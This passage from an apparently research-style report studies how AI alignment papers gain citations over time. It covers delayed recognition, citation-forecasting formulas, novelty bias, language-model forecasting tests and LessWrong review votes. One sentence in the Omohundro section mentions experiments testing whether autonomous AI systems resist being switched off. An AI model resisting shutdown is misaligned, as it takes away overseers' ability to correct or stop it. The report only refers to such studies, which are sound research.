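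### Wiener and Omohundro

The mathematician Norbert Wiener published his 1960 article in *Science*, a journal with readers in every discipline, so it didn't start out in obscurity. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes his example of a machine that plays a war game by rules that don't match what a country wants. The machine could win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and can't make it stop.

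The post's author was struck by how closely these passages matched ideas about AI risk that LessWrong users had already discussed. This suggests that at least some of those users had reached the same concerns without reading Wiener. They recognized the article late, as a predecessor to their ideas rather than a neglected result they were building on. Academic researchers used the article too. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning opens with a quotation from it, in which Wiener says that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

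For an article this old, it's unclear when the delay should start. The share of alignment papers that cite it is undefined for 1970, because there were no alignment papers. Counting those years as zeros would make the article look neglected for decades before there was an alignment research community. A fairer measure starts in the first year with a reasonable number of alignment papers and separately records how other disciplines cited the article before then. Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in AI safety research from 2015, so that year would be a sensible start. The delay within alignment would then be at most a few years, since the 2016 paper quotes Wiener.

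The same change matters less for Omohundro's 2008 paper, since some people were already writing about risks from advanced AI when it came out. Its most likely prince is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which presented a similar argument to far more readers. If few authors cited Omohundro before 2014, and those who cite him usually cite Bostrom too, that would support this explanation. But the book may also have reduced the paper's citations, because an author who learned the argument from Bostrom might cite only him. More recently, developers have built AI systems that can act on their own for hours, so researchers can now test whether such systems resist being switched off. A rise in citations after those experiments would have a technological cause, even if Bostrom had caused an earlier rise.

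### The other four recent papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* received attention as soon as it appeared on 21 June 2016. OpenAI announced it that day in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which called the problems "very practical" and reported that people were already building some of them into OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing reinforcement-learning agents. A day later, Olah (2016) wrote in Google's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of AI risks had been hypothetical and that researchers should base such discussion on real machine-learning work.

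Both announcements came from organisations that had helped to write the paper, so they are evidence of publicity rather than of how readers responded. Sodhani's *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2018) is better evidence. In this guest post for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, Sodhani called the paper still one of the most important pieces on AI safety two years after it appeared. A neglected paper would be unlikely to get that description, even from a sympathetic publisher. Its citation rate after 2018 is less clear. The paper appeared just as safety research was starting to grow quickly, so its yearly citations could have risen for years while the share of safety papers citing it stayed the same.

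There is less evidence about the other three papers. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" could have gained readers both among people worried about advanced AI and among roboticists, who need machines to learn what a person wants during a shared task. A citation curve that combines the two groups would be hard to interpret, because one group's interest could fade while the other's grew.

Recognition of the debate paper, which the computer-science bibliography DBLP lists as a 2018 preprint, may have depended on better technology. Its first machine experiment used images of handwritten digits because language models couldn't yet argue usefully in text. If its citations rose once the models could, the delay would resemble that of the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper, whose recognition depended on lasers. Nobody has yet shown that such a rise happened, and better language models are only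 a plausible cause if it did.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared as a preprint and as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. It introduced terms such as "inner alignment", the problem of making a trained model's own objective match the one used in training. Forum members often use these terms without linking to the source, so its citations and pingbacks probably understate its influence. A search for the terms would find some of the unlinked mentions.

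The dated evidence supports the following provisional grouping.

| Work | Group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry (1952) | Early, then accelerated | Long use in several fields before machine-learning researchers adopted it |
| Wiener (1960) | Late within alignment, unknown elsewhere | Alignment researchers took it up decades later |
| Omohundro (2008) | Unknown | No dated evidence of how it was received |
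| Concrete problems (2016) | Early, later course unknown | Immediate publicity and high standing in 2018 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Unknown | No dated evidence of how it was received |
| Human preferences (2017) | Early, then probably accelerated | Follow-up work from the start, then use in language models |
| Debate (2018) | Unknown | No dated evidence of how it was received |
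| Learned optimization (2019) | Unknown | No dated evidence of how it was received |

No work is in the "early and steady" or "still little cited" groups because both require yearly citation counts. "Early" here means that people noticed or used a work soon after it appeared, not necessarily that they cited it often.

### Citing the method or engaging with the safety argument

Christiano and colleagues had a safety reason for learning rewards from people. It's hard to write down a reward that captures exactly what someone wants, and an agent that maximises the wrong reward may do something harmful. Other researchers can use the method without caring about this problem, for example to make a chatbot more pleasant. A rise in the paper's citations could therefore mean that more people train models this way, that more people study whether it makes models safe, or both.

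Later works cite the 2017 paper for different reasons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* cites it as a new application of a statistical model, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats it as the primary reference for the technique. In a 2022 paper, Brad Knox and colleagues questioned its assumption that people prefer the clip with more total reward. They proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible choices. If they are right, a system trained on the usual assumption could learn the wrong goal. Their paper is about models of human choice, but this possibility bears directly on the safety argument.

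A citation's source is thus a useful but unreliable clue. Riedel told Steinhardt that total citation counts wouldn't be enough to identify notable papers, because he would need to know whether papers on the safety of transformative AI cited them. Counting only those citations would exclude most of the chatbot papers. But a safety paper may use RLHF only to prepare a model for another experiment, and a statistician outside safety research may find a serious flaw in RLHF.

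The better approach is to read the sentences around the citations. A researcher could take a random sample of citing papers from each year and put each one into one of these groups:

- It uses or modifies the method to get a system to perform a task.
- It tests, extends or disputes a claim about whether the method makes systems do what people want.
- It mentions the paper only as background.

The groups overlap, so a second reader should classify the same papers without seeing the first reader's answers. For example, a paper that changes the method to stop models from flattering their users belongs in both of the first two groups. The readers need a rule for such cases before they start.

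In a hypothetical example, 100 papers cite a work in 2019, and 30 of them engage with its safety argument. In 2024, 2,000 papers cite it, and 60 engage with the argument. If the safety field grew by 33 percent a year, it was about 4.2 times as large in 2024, while engagement had only doubled, so the average safety researcher had become less likely to discuss the argument. Total citations alone would suggest the opposite, because they grew 20-fold.

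Small samples make such comparisons unreliable when engagement is rare. If the researcher reads 100 of the 2,000 papers from 2024 and finds three that engage, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent, or from 12 papers to 170. That range is too wide to show whether engagement rose or fell. Reading more papers from the later years would help. So would adding a separate sample of citing papers that mention safety or alignment in the abstract, as long as the final estimate weights each sample separately.

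The distinction means different things for the other works. Bradley and Terry made no argument about AI safety, so nobody can engage with one by citing them. Wiener and Omohundro offered arguments rather than methods, so the important difference is between authors who examine the argument and those who quote it in an introduction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably gets many citations of the second kind, because it's a convenient reference for the statement that AI systems can cause accidents. An author could use debate simply to get more accurate answers, without asking whether a human judge could supervise a system more capable than the judge. Citation counts of either kind can't settle the dispute over whether RLHF has made AI safer.

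### Why famous papers can't show how much is missed

These eight works are on the list because they are well known, so they can't show how often good work is missed. Even if none of them had been recognized late, the field could still contain many useful papers that nobody has read.

The predecessors of the 2017 preferences paper are a better place to look for neglected work. Christiano and colleagues say their way of collecting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who never tested their version with real people. Riad Akrour and colleagues had also trained agents on human preferences in 2012 and 2014, but they asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour instead of short clips, which Christiano and colleagues estimate takes about ten times as much human time per comparison. Another earlier system, TAMER, learned from people rating an agent's behaviour as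 they watched.

These papers may have received too little credit, or the idea may have become useful only with the later improvements. To find out how often such work is missed, a researcher would need to trace what happened to every paper on learning from human feedback published in, say, 2012, including those that nobody followed up.

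## How far early citations forecast later ones

Alignment papers from 2023 have only about three years of citations, compared with more than a decade for papers from 2012, so anyone judging the newer papers must forecast their later citations. The best-known formula for doing this comes from *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013). It works fairly well for papers that attract citations soon after they appear, but it can't predict the awakening of a sleeping beauty.

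### Attraction, ageing and fitness

Wang, Song and Barabási's model multiplies cumulative advantage, ageing and fitness. Cumulative advantage is the tendency of papers that already have many citations to attract more. The ageing curve is lognormal, so it rises fairly quickly after publication and then declines slowly. Fitness allows some papers to draw a stronger response than others of the same age with the same number of citations. The researchers infer a paper's fitness from its citations and don't try to measure its quality.

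Together these give the total number of citations a paper has received by age t:

c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as a paper ages. μ determines how soon this rise happens, and σ determines how long it takes. λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, and m is the average length of a reference list. Wang, Song and Barabási set m to 30 for every paper because other values gave much the same results.

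Under the formula, a paper of any age gains citations at a rate proportional to λ, to the height of the ageing curve at that age, and to c(t) + m. The m term makes every paper behave as if it started with 30 citations. Without it, an uncited paper could never get its first citation. Existing citations noticeably raise the rate only for papers that end up with more than about eight citations.

As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches

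m(e^λ − 1).

A paper's final citation total depends only on its fitness, λ. Because λ is in an exponent, small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the predicted total. A λ of 1 gives about 52 citations, 2 gives about 192, and 3 gives about 573.

### Two papers that look alike at three years

Two invented papers both have m = 30 and σ = 1, with t in years. The slower paper has λ = 2 and μ = 1.5, and the faster one has λ = 1 and μ = 0.5.

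| Age in years | Slower paper, total citations | Faster paper, total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 23 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 59 | 41 |
| 10 | 115 | 49 |
| 20 | 164 | 51 |
| Final | 192 | 52 |

The slower paper has fewer citations than the other after two years and nearly the same number after three, but it ends with almost four times as many.

The yearly counts show trends that the totals don't. Over the first three years, the slower paper receives about 4, 11 and 14 citations, while the faster one receives 11, 13 and 9. The slower paper's count is still rising, and the faster one's has begun to fall. But chance alone could easily move any of these counts by three or four, and growth in the field could produce the same rise. If the field doubled every year, the slower paper's citations relative to the field's size would be about 4, 6 and 4, with no upward trend. This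 is a serious problem in alignment, where the number of safety papers at conferences has grown about that fast.

Neither paper is a sleeping beauty, because both had a respectable number of citations by year three. The formula produced their curves exactly, so they are easier to forecast than the curves of real papers.

### How well the model did

Wang, Song and Barabási worked mainly with 463,348 papers from the *Physical Review* journals. They first showed that the formula could describe citations that had already occurred. When they rescaled the citation histories of 7,775 papers from 1950 to 1980 by each paper's own λ, μ and σ, the histories fell onto a single curve. This is evidence that the formula has the right general shape, but a formula with three adjustable numbers per paper can fit many past histories without being able to predict later citations.

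They also compared papers published in 1990 by three journals of very different prominence, *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. Papers with a λ near 1 had different citation counts in their first few years but similar ones by year 20, close to the predicted final total of 51.5. Among papers that had received five to nine citations by year two, the counts diverged over time. It seems likely that the λ values were calculated from the same citation histories. If so, choosing papers with equal λ largely means choosing papers with equal final totals, and the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

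Wang, Song and Barabási fitted their model to the early citations of 4,492 physics papers from the 1960s (five years of data according to the main text, ten according to a figure caption) and forecast each paper's total at 30 years. For 93.5 percent of the papers, the real total was within two standard deviations of the forecast. The older logistic, Bass and Gompertz growth models underestimated the totals for more than half the papers by over two standard deviations.

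Physics Today's *Model predicts future citation rate for recently published journal articles* reports two facts that qualify the 93.5 percent figure. Many papers had a wide range of uncertainty, and a forecast with a wide range is easier to count as correct. The 6.5 percent of papers that the model missed started slowly and became significant more than five years after publication.

The second qualification, which matters more for delayed recognition, is that the test included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years. A paper in van Raan's deep sleep gets at most five in that time, so the test excluded all such papers. The success rate therefore applies to papers that physicists had already noticed.

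### The dispute over prediction errors

A year later, Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and found that the model predicted long-term citations worse than using the short-term count as the forecast. (This is Jian Wang; Dashun Wang led the work on the model.) For 14.75 percent of papers, the fitted values were unreasonably large, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. With t in years and m = 30, such a paper would take more than 148 years to reach the middle of its ageing curve and would end with over 660,000 citations.

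*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributes these errors to overfitting, meaning that the model had matched accidental details of a short history. Standard regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values during fitting, avoids the problem. The paper also states that the model beat the simple method with or without this correction.

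Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each side scored the forecasts. If 99 forecasts are each wrong by 20 citations and one is wrong by 660,000, the average error is about 6,600, which is terrible, but 99 of the 100 forecasts could still count as acceptable. Anyone who uses the model should look at both the average error and the share of acceptable forecasts.

Regularisation improves most forecasts by pulling a paper's values towards those of typical papers. But sleeping beauties are not typical, so removing absurd forecasts this way would also tend to remove the few correct forecasts of very late success.

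### Fifty years of physics papers

In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed a similar set of physics papers for longer. They studied 4,669 papers that were published between 1960 and 1968 and had at least ten citations within five years. Only about a fifth of the journals' papers met that condition. They grouped the papers by the shape of their citation histories over 50 years, regardless of how many citations each had.

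| How quickly citations came | Papers | Share of 50-year total received in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1,686 | over 50% |
| Fairly fast | 1,654 | about 24% |
| Fairly slow | 955 | 14% |
| Slowest | 374 | 7% |

At two years, the four groups had similar numbers of citations. By ten years the slower groups had more than the faster ones, and after 50 years the slowest group had the highest median. A paper in that group had about a 60 percent chance of being in the most-cited tenth of the whole set. This implies that the slowest 8 percent of papers made up nearly half of that top tenth, and that nobody could have identified them from their two-year counts.

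Reia and Fontanari then used the 2013 model to forecast total citations at 50 years from ten years of data. For the fastest group, assuming no further citations gave the best forecast, which gives some support to Wang, Mei and Hicks. The model did better than the alternatives for the other three groups. It forecast the two faster groups well, which made up 71.5 percent of the papers, but its forecasts for the slowest group were off by about 40 percent on average. Citations to these papers typically sped up again about 20 years after publication, which could not be foreseen from ten years of data.

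Reia and Fontanari provide strong evidence that early citation counts are poor at identifying which well-received papers will matter most decades later. Their data don't support their broader conclusion that short-term counts are "essentially worthless" for evaluating research. Every paper in their study had already passed the ten-citation threshold, so they didn't test whether early citations separate those papers from the four fifths they left out.

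### Why the model fails on sleeping beauties

A paper with almost no citations gives the model very little data to fit. For example, a paper might have two citations after three years. With σ = 1, the values λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.5 match that total and predict a final total of 3, but λ = 4 and μ = 3.2 match it just as well and predict about 1,600. Only the timing of the two citations could help to choose between these forecasts, and one missing database record would change the timing data.

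More years with few or no citations don't settle whether a paper will be recognised later, because they favour a low forecast either way. That forecast is right for the great majority of such papers, so a model trained to minimise its average error will learn to give it.

The cause of an awakening is also usually missing from the data. The formula assumes that a paper's fitness never changes and that interest fades on a schedule set from the start. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that it can't account for "second acts" such as the new citations to old superconductivity papers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Their other example is Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, which became widely cited only four decades later, once network science had emerged. Predicting that rise from even a complete record of the work's first thirty years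 of citations would have also required foreseeing a new discipline.

The model also assumes one growth rate for the whole literature, which doesn't hold for alignment because the number of safety papers at conferences surged in 2024. Fitting the model to a 2019 paper's first five years would attribute part of that surge to the paper's own fitness, or miss the surge entirely if the data stopped at 2023.

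### Novel papers in short and long windows

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that slow recognition affects novel work more than other work. Forecasts based on a short citation window, the number of years over which a study counts citations, are therefore unfair to novel papers as well as noisy.

They treated a paper as novel if its reference list brought together journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair counted for more if the two journals had little in common. To judge this, they looked at which other journals each one had appeared alongside in reference lists over the previous three years and calculated the cosine similarity of the two records. The paper's score is the sum, over its new pairs, of

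1 − cosine similarity.

For example, suppose one journal has appeared alongside three others 3, 0 and 5 times, and a second has appeared alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. Their similarity is 0.81, so citing them together for the first time adds 0.19 to the score. Two journals that shared no such connections would add 1.

An earlier version of the study, a 2017 working paper by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, uses as an example a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann that combined an electron microscope with an automatic slicer to map brain tissue in three dimensions. The 2004 paper cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. Its novelty score of 5.79 put it in the most novel 1 percent of its field, but it didn't reach the most-cited 1 percent in biology until 2012. All nine new pairs involved *Nature Materials*, which launched in 2002, so some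 of the paper's apparent novelty may have been due to the journal being new.

The main sample was about 660,000 articles published in 2001, of which 89 percent made no new pair. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field, and moderately novel if it made new pairs but scored lower. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) summarised how these papers fared compared with similar papers that made no new pairs:

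| Citation window | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | Less likely to be in the most-cited 1% | No significant advantage |
| 4 to 8 years | More likely | No significant advantage |
| 9 years or more | More likely, with a growing advantage | More likely |

After 14 years, highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of being in the most-cited 1 percent. That raises a chance of 1 in 100 to about 1.4 in 100, so nearly all highly novel papers still missed the top 1 percent. Their citation counts also varied more, and they appeared in journals with impact factors 18 percent lower. They were not significantly more likely to be highly cited in their own fields, so the extra success came from citations in other fields.

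To exclude trivial combinations, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This probably makes novel papers look better than they are, because it leaves out combinations that everyone ignored for longer, the kind of work most likely to be recognized late. It also means nobody could calculate a paper's novelty score on the day it appeared.

### Does this carry over to alignment?

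The general pattern is plausible for alignment, but the measure is a poor fit and the specific numbers of years may not transfer.

Much early alignment work was conceptual and dealt with what could go wrong in systems that nobody had yet built. It often appeared in forum posts or reports with short reference lists that included few journal articles. An essay that introduced a new problem could score zero for novelty because it cited two books and a blog, while an unremarkable paper could score well because it cited one economics journal and one robotics journal. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan say that new combinations are only one source of breakthroughs.

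Recognition of conceptual work is also delayed because many claims about advanced AI couldn't be tested by experiment until suitable systems existed. Few of the 2001 papers had this problem, since other researchers can extend a new laboratory method within months. Faster publishing doesn't shorten that wait, but it might shorten the delay for applied alignment papers if Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues are right that attention depends on the number of new papers rather than on time. A novel method might then show its advantage before year four.

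A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Several readers could rate the novelty of alignment papers and posts from 2016 to 2019 from the text alone. A researcher could then compare each work's citation rank among others of the same year after two, three, five and seven years. The readers would recognise the famous works, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis without any work that a reader knew.

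### Asking language models to forecast

A model that uses a paper's text could in principle avoid the main weakness of the 2013 formula because it can be applied before the paper has any citations, but the early results are modest.

In *Predicting Award Winning Research Papers at Publication Time*, Vella, Vitaletti and Silvestri (2024) trained a small classifier to recognise winners of best-paper awards at 32 computer science conferences, using each paper's abstract and the network of citations among the works in its reference list. The classifier reached a macro F1 score of 0.694, where 1 is perfect. It was good at ruling papers out but produced many false positives. Real use would be even harder, because award winners made up about 8 percent of the 10,000 papers in the experiment but only roughly 3 in 10,000 of the full dataset. The strongest clue was that winners tended to cite works that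 rarely cited each other, which resembles the new combinations in the novelty study.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven general-purpose language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as forecasters. Each model received information from before a cutoff date, usually January 2025, and had no internet access. In the citation task, it was given four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference, with their titles, abstracts and authors. It had to pick the most cited paper, rank all four, or assign each to a citation range such as 10 to 50. Ye and colleagues took the correct answers from Google Scholar in November 2025.

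Models could answer directly or first use tools to search citation records for papers from 2021 to 2024. The tools raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points on average. They made little difference to a second task, in which the models had to say whether a paper appeared in the secondary "Findings" volume, appeared in the main conference, or won an outstanding-paper or best-paper award.

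With four options, random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On papers from after the cutoff, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.6 percent. Six of the eleven models beat 25 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero. A score that far below chance suggests a cause other than poor judgement. In 29 percent of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined, the model ran out of allowed steps before answering. These models were current in late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

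The larger limitation is that the citation counts date from less than a year after the cutoff, so the task rewards a model for spotting papers that quickly become popular. A model could do very well by learning that famous authors and fashionable topics attract citations, and it would then rate a future sleeping beauty near the bottom. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may miss contributions whose influence builds slowly.

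A longer test is difficult to run on past papers. A current model can't truly forecast the later citations of a 2017 alignment paper, because its training data include what happened next. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2018, which would be expensive, or record forecasts for today's papers and wait.

### What a two- or three-year window can support

Citation totals never fall, so an early count sets a minimum for later ones. If an alignment paper from 2023 has 200 citations, many researchers have already noticed it. A low count supports only a forecast that the paper will probably stay little cited. If two papers each have 30 citations after three years, those counts give no basis for predicting which will be cited more.

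Short windows are also unreliable for comparing groups of papers that gather citations at different speeds. Wang, Song and Barabási used their model to explain why the impact factor of *Cell*, which depends on citations in roughly the first two years, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade. They estimated that between 1996 and 2005 the expected final total for a *Cell* paper rose from 366 citations to 573, while the typical time for citations to arrive grew from 2.4 years to 4. A funder who compared conceptual and applied alignment work after two years could likewise mistake later citations for fewer citations and cut the kind of work that was improving.

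The length of a citation window also depends on whether people count calendar years or months. In the novelty study, the three-year window for a 2001 paper ended in December 2003, so a paper from December 2001 had only about two years to gather citations. Alignment moves quickly, so it's better to count months from the first public version.

Longer windows would be better, but most alignment work is too recent for them. With data through 2025 and the same way of counting, a nine-year window covers only papers from 2017 or earlier. For now, researchers can report both three-year and five-year counts and check whether the ranking of papers changes between them. A funder reviewing work from 2023 could also record which little-cited projects its reviewers expect to matter, and why, then compare those forecasts with the citation curves in 2028 and 2032.

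## How to test whether citations track later judged importance

A forecast of a paper's citations helps a funder only if highly cited papers tend to be the ones people later consider important. Testing this requires a later judgement of importance, such as an award or a vote, that doesn't simply reflect citation counts. There seems to be no such test for alignment papers yet, but several studies have run parts of it on AI research in general. LessWrong members also vote every year on posts, some of which are alignment work.

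### Choosing the judgement

The available judgements differ in who makes them, how long they take, and how much the judges know about a work's popularity.

| Judgement | Who judges | Usual delay | Do judges know how popular the work is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-of-time award | A conference committee | About ten years | Almost certainly |
| Expert survey | Whoever the organiser invites | Any | Usually, at least roughly |
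| LessWrong annual review | Forum members | One to two years | Yes, each post shows its score |
| Course syllabus | Individual teachers | A few years | Usually, at least roughly |
| Use in deployed systems | Developers | Varies | Perhaps, but it matters less to them |

Test-of-time awards allow the longest delay between publication and judgment, but committees may use citation counts to draw up their shortlists, which would make a correlation between awards and citations partly circular. The awards also cover only papers from the conference that gives them, which excludes preprints such as the debate and learned-optimization papers. A conference that waits ten years won't judge alignment papers from 2017 until 2027.

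Survey questions can be precise and cover any kind of work, including forum posts, but the answers depend on who takes part, and people can only rate what they have read. Syllabuses are biased towards papers that are easy to teach. A teacher may also include a work in a course without thinking highly of every part of it, as the UT Austin slides on the 2017 preferences paper show.

Adoption by developers is the most independent of the five judgements, because developers probably care more about whether a method works than about its citations. But adoption measures commercial usefulness, so it can't show the importance of work that nobody can deploy, such as a warning like Wiener's. Adoption records are also incomplete because companies don't disclose everything they use.

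### LessWrong scores and later votes

LessWrong posts have a score called karma, which readers raise or lower by voting. Most of the voting happens soon after a post appears. The site also holds a review every winter, in which members nominate, review and vote on posts that are one to two years old. *LessWrong Review* describes this as a way to see whether posts still provide value once the initial hype has faded.

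If the review votes simply followed karma, the review would add little information. *2019 Review*, the site's announcement of results for posts from 2019, reports "little correlation" between votes and karma in both of the first two years. Readers calculated a correlation of 0.355 for the 2018 posts, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of its author. These correlations are moderate, with karma accounting for between 13 and 18 percent of the variation in the votes.

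A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, compared its posts' karma with a vote on the best posts of the previous decade and found a rank correlation of 0.47. The member assigned a rank of 1,000 to every post outside the 371 with the most karma, and a different number would have changed the result.

Both comparisons used a post's karma at the time of the analysis, so neither is a clean test of early scores. Voters could also see the karma. High-karma posts stay on the front page longer, so more people have read them and can vote for them. Both effects would raise the correlation. One reader thought the relationship in the 2018 data held until about 150 karma and then became unclear. The reader suspected that very popular posts gain votes because they are already popular.

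The nomination process probably lowers the correlation, since it removes most posts before the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* counts 5,330 posts from that year, of which 579 received a nomination vote, 363 received at least two, and 168 also received a written review and reached the final vote. Voters therefore compared only the top 3 percent of posts. A post that everyone had overlooked had almost no chance of reaching the final vote. For 2024, *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 196 posts had at least one review and a positive vote total, and that the site will display 50 of them as the year's best.

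Karma also affects how much each vote counts. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the organisers multiply a member's votes by a number that depends on the member's karma, about 8 or 9 for most long-term members and as high as 14 for a few. Each extra point requires about twice as much karma as the last, which limits the difference, but people whose writing is popular on the forum still have more say in what is judged valuable.

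*The LessWrong Team was selling dollars for 86 cents* describes a bot that uses karma to forecast whether a post will finish in the review's top fifty. When a post reaches 100 karma, the bot opens a betting market on that outcome, starting at a 14 percent chance. A bet against the post costs 86 cents for each dollar it could pay out. The title suggests this was a bargain, so the true chance was probably below 14 percent.

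Even 14 percent would make 100 karma a useful signal, because only about 0.9 percent of all posts from 2022 could finish in the top fifty. But about six in seven posts that reached 100 karma would still miss the top fifty, and the 14 percent doesn't show how many top-fifty posts never reached 100 karma. A better test would save every post's karma after 30 days and compare it with the later votes.

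### When judges disagree about value

In the review of 2019 posts, 88 people voted on 116 posts. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came second, after Christiano's "What failure looks like". Forum members had recognized it within about two years, regardless of how often academic papers cited it.

Another alignment post, "Thoughts on Human Models", ranked far down the list. It argued that trying to make AI safe by having it model people could be dangerous. A colleague of one of the authors called it one of the five or so most important posts of the previous five years for people working on AI safety. Another commenter doubted there was any workable alternative and thought most of the dangers the post described were small compared with the general problem of alignment. The colleague hadn't written a review before the vote, partly because praise from a co-worker seemed unlikely to carry much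 weight. A review might have changed the result, so the ranking partly reflects who wrote reviews.

Jacob Pfau opened a small play-money market on a similar question and made himself the only judge, so he didn't have to combine several judges' opinions. In Manifold's *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was most significant?*, traders predicted which work Pfau would say had contributed most to progress on alignment and safety. He called the criterion "obviously very subjective". In December 2024, no option was above 18 percent. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, was at 15 percent, and "Discovering Agents" was at 14. "Risks from Learned Optimization" and "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's method for training a model with feedback from AI, were both at 6.

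The market had only eleven traders and 328 units of play money, and it's unclear how it resolved. Even a clear result would have measured only how well traders knew one researcher's taste. Still, they gave "Discovering Agents", a theoretical paper on how to define an agent, more than twice the chance they gave a training method from a leading AI company. A ranking by citations would probably have reversed that order.

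Even people who agree that RLHF research was influential disagree about whether it did good. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems with that approach. He argued that building the basic version made those problems easier to study and supplied parts that more ambitious proposals, such as debate, would need.

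Christiano did not think RLHF had sped up AI much. He argued that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had impressed people mainly because it was easy to use and because they hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved.

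The two then came closer to agreeing on the numbers. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 percent to it. He guessed that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra money would speed up dangerous progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment.

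Another commenter argued that safety researchers' early work on RLHF couldn't have helped. If others would have developed the method anyway, the work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that it matters when and how people develop a method, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

A survey should ask separately how influential a paper was and whether it made AI safer on balance. Both sides would probably rank the 2017 preferences paper near the top for influence, but they would give opposite answers about whether the research made AI safer. Citations could therefore match judgements of influence well without helping a funder judge the effect on safety.

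### Award winners in AI research

The easiest test is to compare citations with awards, because the winners are public. In *CausalCite*, Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023) collected 72 test-of-time winners from ten leading AI conferences. For each winner, they added ten random non-winning papers from the same conference and year, for a total of 792 papers. The correlation between citation count and winning was 0.491.

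Kumar and colleagues' own measure did better, with a correlation of 0.639. It estimates how much the papers that cite a work gained from building on it. For each citing paper, they look for up to ten papers from the same year with similar titles and abstracts that do not build on the work. They then compare citations on a logarithmic scale. If a citing paper has 1,000 citations and its matches have 100 each, the difference is log₁₀(1,000) − log₁₀(100) = 1. A work's score is the sum of these differences over all the papers that cite it.

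The score is the average gain multiplied by the number of citing papers, so it still depends heavily on citations. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, had 68,064 citations and an average gain of 0.771, for a score of about 52,500. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a paper nobody has cited can't get a positive score. The measure therefore can't find neglected papers, though it may help to rank well-known ones.

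The correlation of 0.491 also depends on how Kumar and colleagues built the sample. One paper in eleven was a winner, a much higher share than at a real conference. NeurIPS, for example, accepted 414 papers in 2014. With only one winner among that many papers, and the same citation gap between winners and other papers relative to the spread within each group, the correlation would fall to about 0.10, even though citations would separate winners from other papers just as well.

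Mixing fields may have had the opposite effect, making citations look worse at identifying winners than they are. The winners in computer vision had 7,238 citations on average, compared with 1,785 for those in language processing, so a vision paper that won nothing could easily have more citations than a language-processing winner. Ranking each winner only against papers from its own conference and year would avoid this.

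Another weakness is that Kumar and colleagues used citation totals from after the awards, so some citations may have come because a paper won. Using totals from the year before each award would be a fairer test, though the committee could still have seen them.

They also tested best-paper awards, which committees give when a paper is new. Their measure correlated at only 0.348 with these awards in a sample of 74 winners and 370 other papers. The lower figure fits their explanation that choosing a best paper requires a forecast, while choosing a test-of-time winner requires only hindsight. But test-of-time committees can also see how often a paper has been cited, which would make their choices agree better with a citation-based measure.

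*Go Wide, Go Deep* (Mohapatra, Maiti and colleagues, 2019) arranges the papers that cite a work in a tree, based on how they cite each other, with the original work at the root. A paper that cites only the original starts a new branch. A paper that also cites others in the tree goes below whichever of them puts it on the longest chain. The depth of the tree is the length of its longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of papers at any one level.

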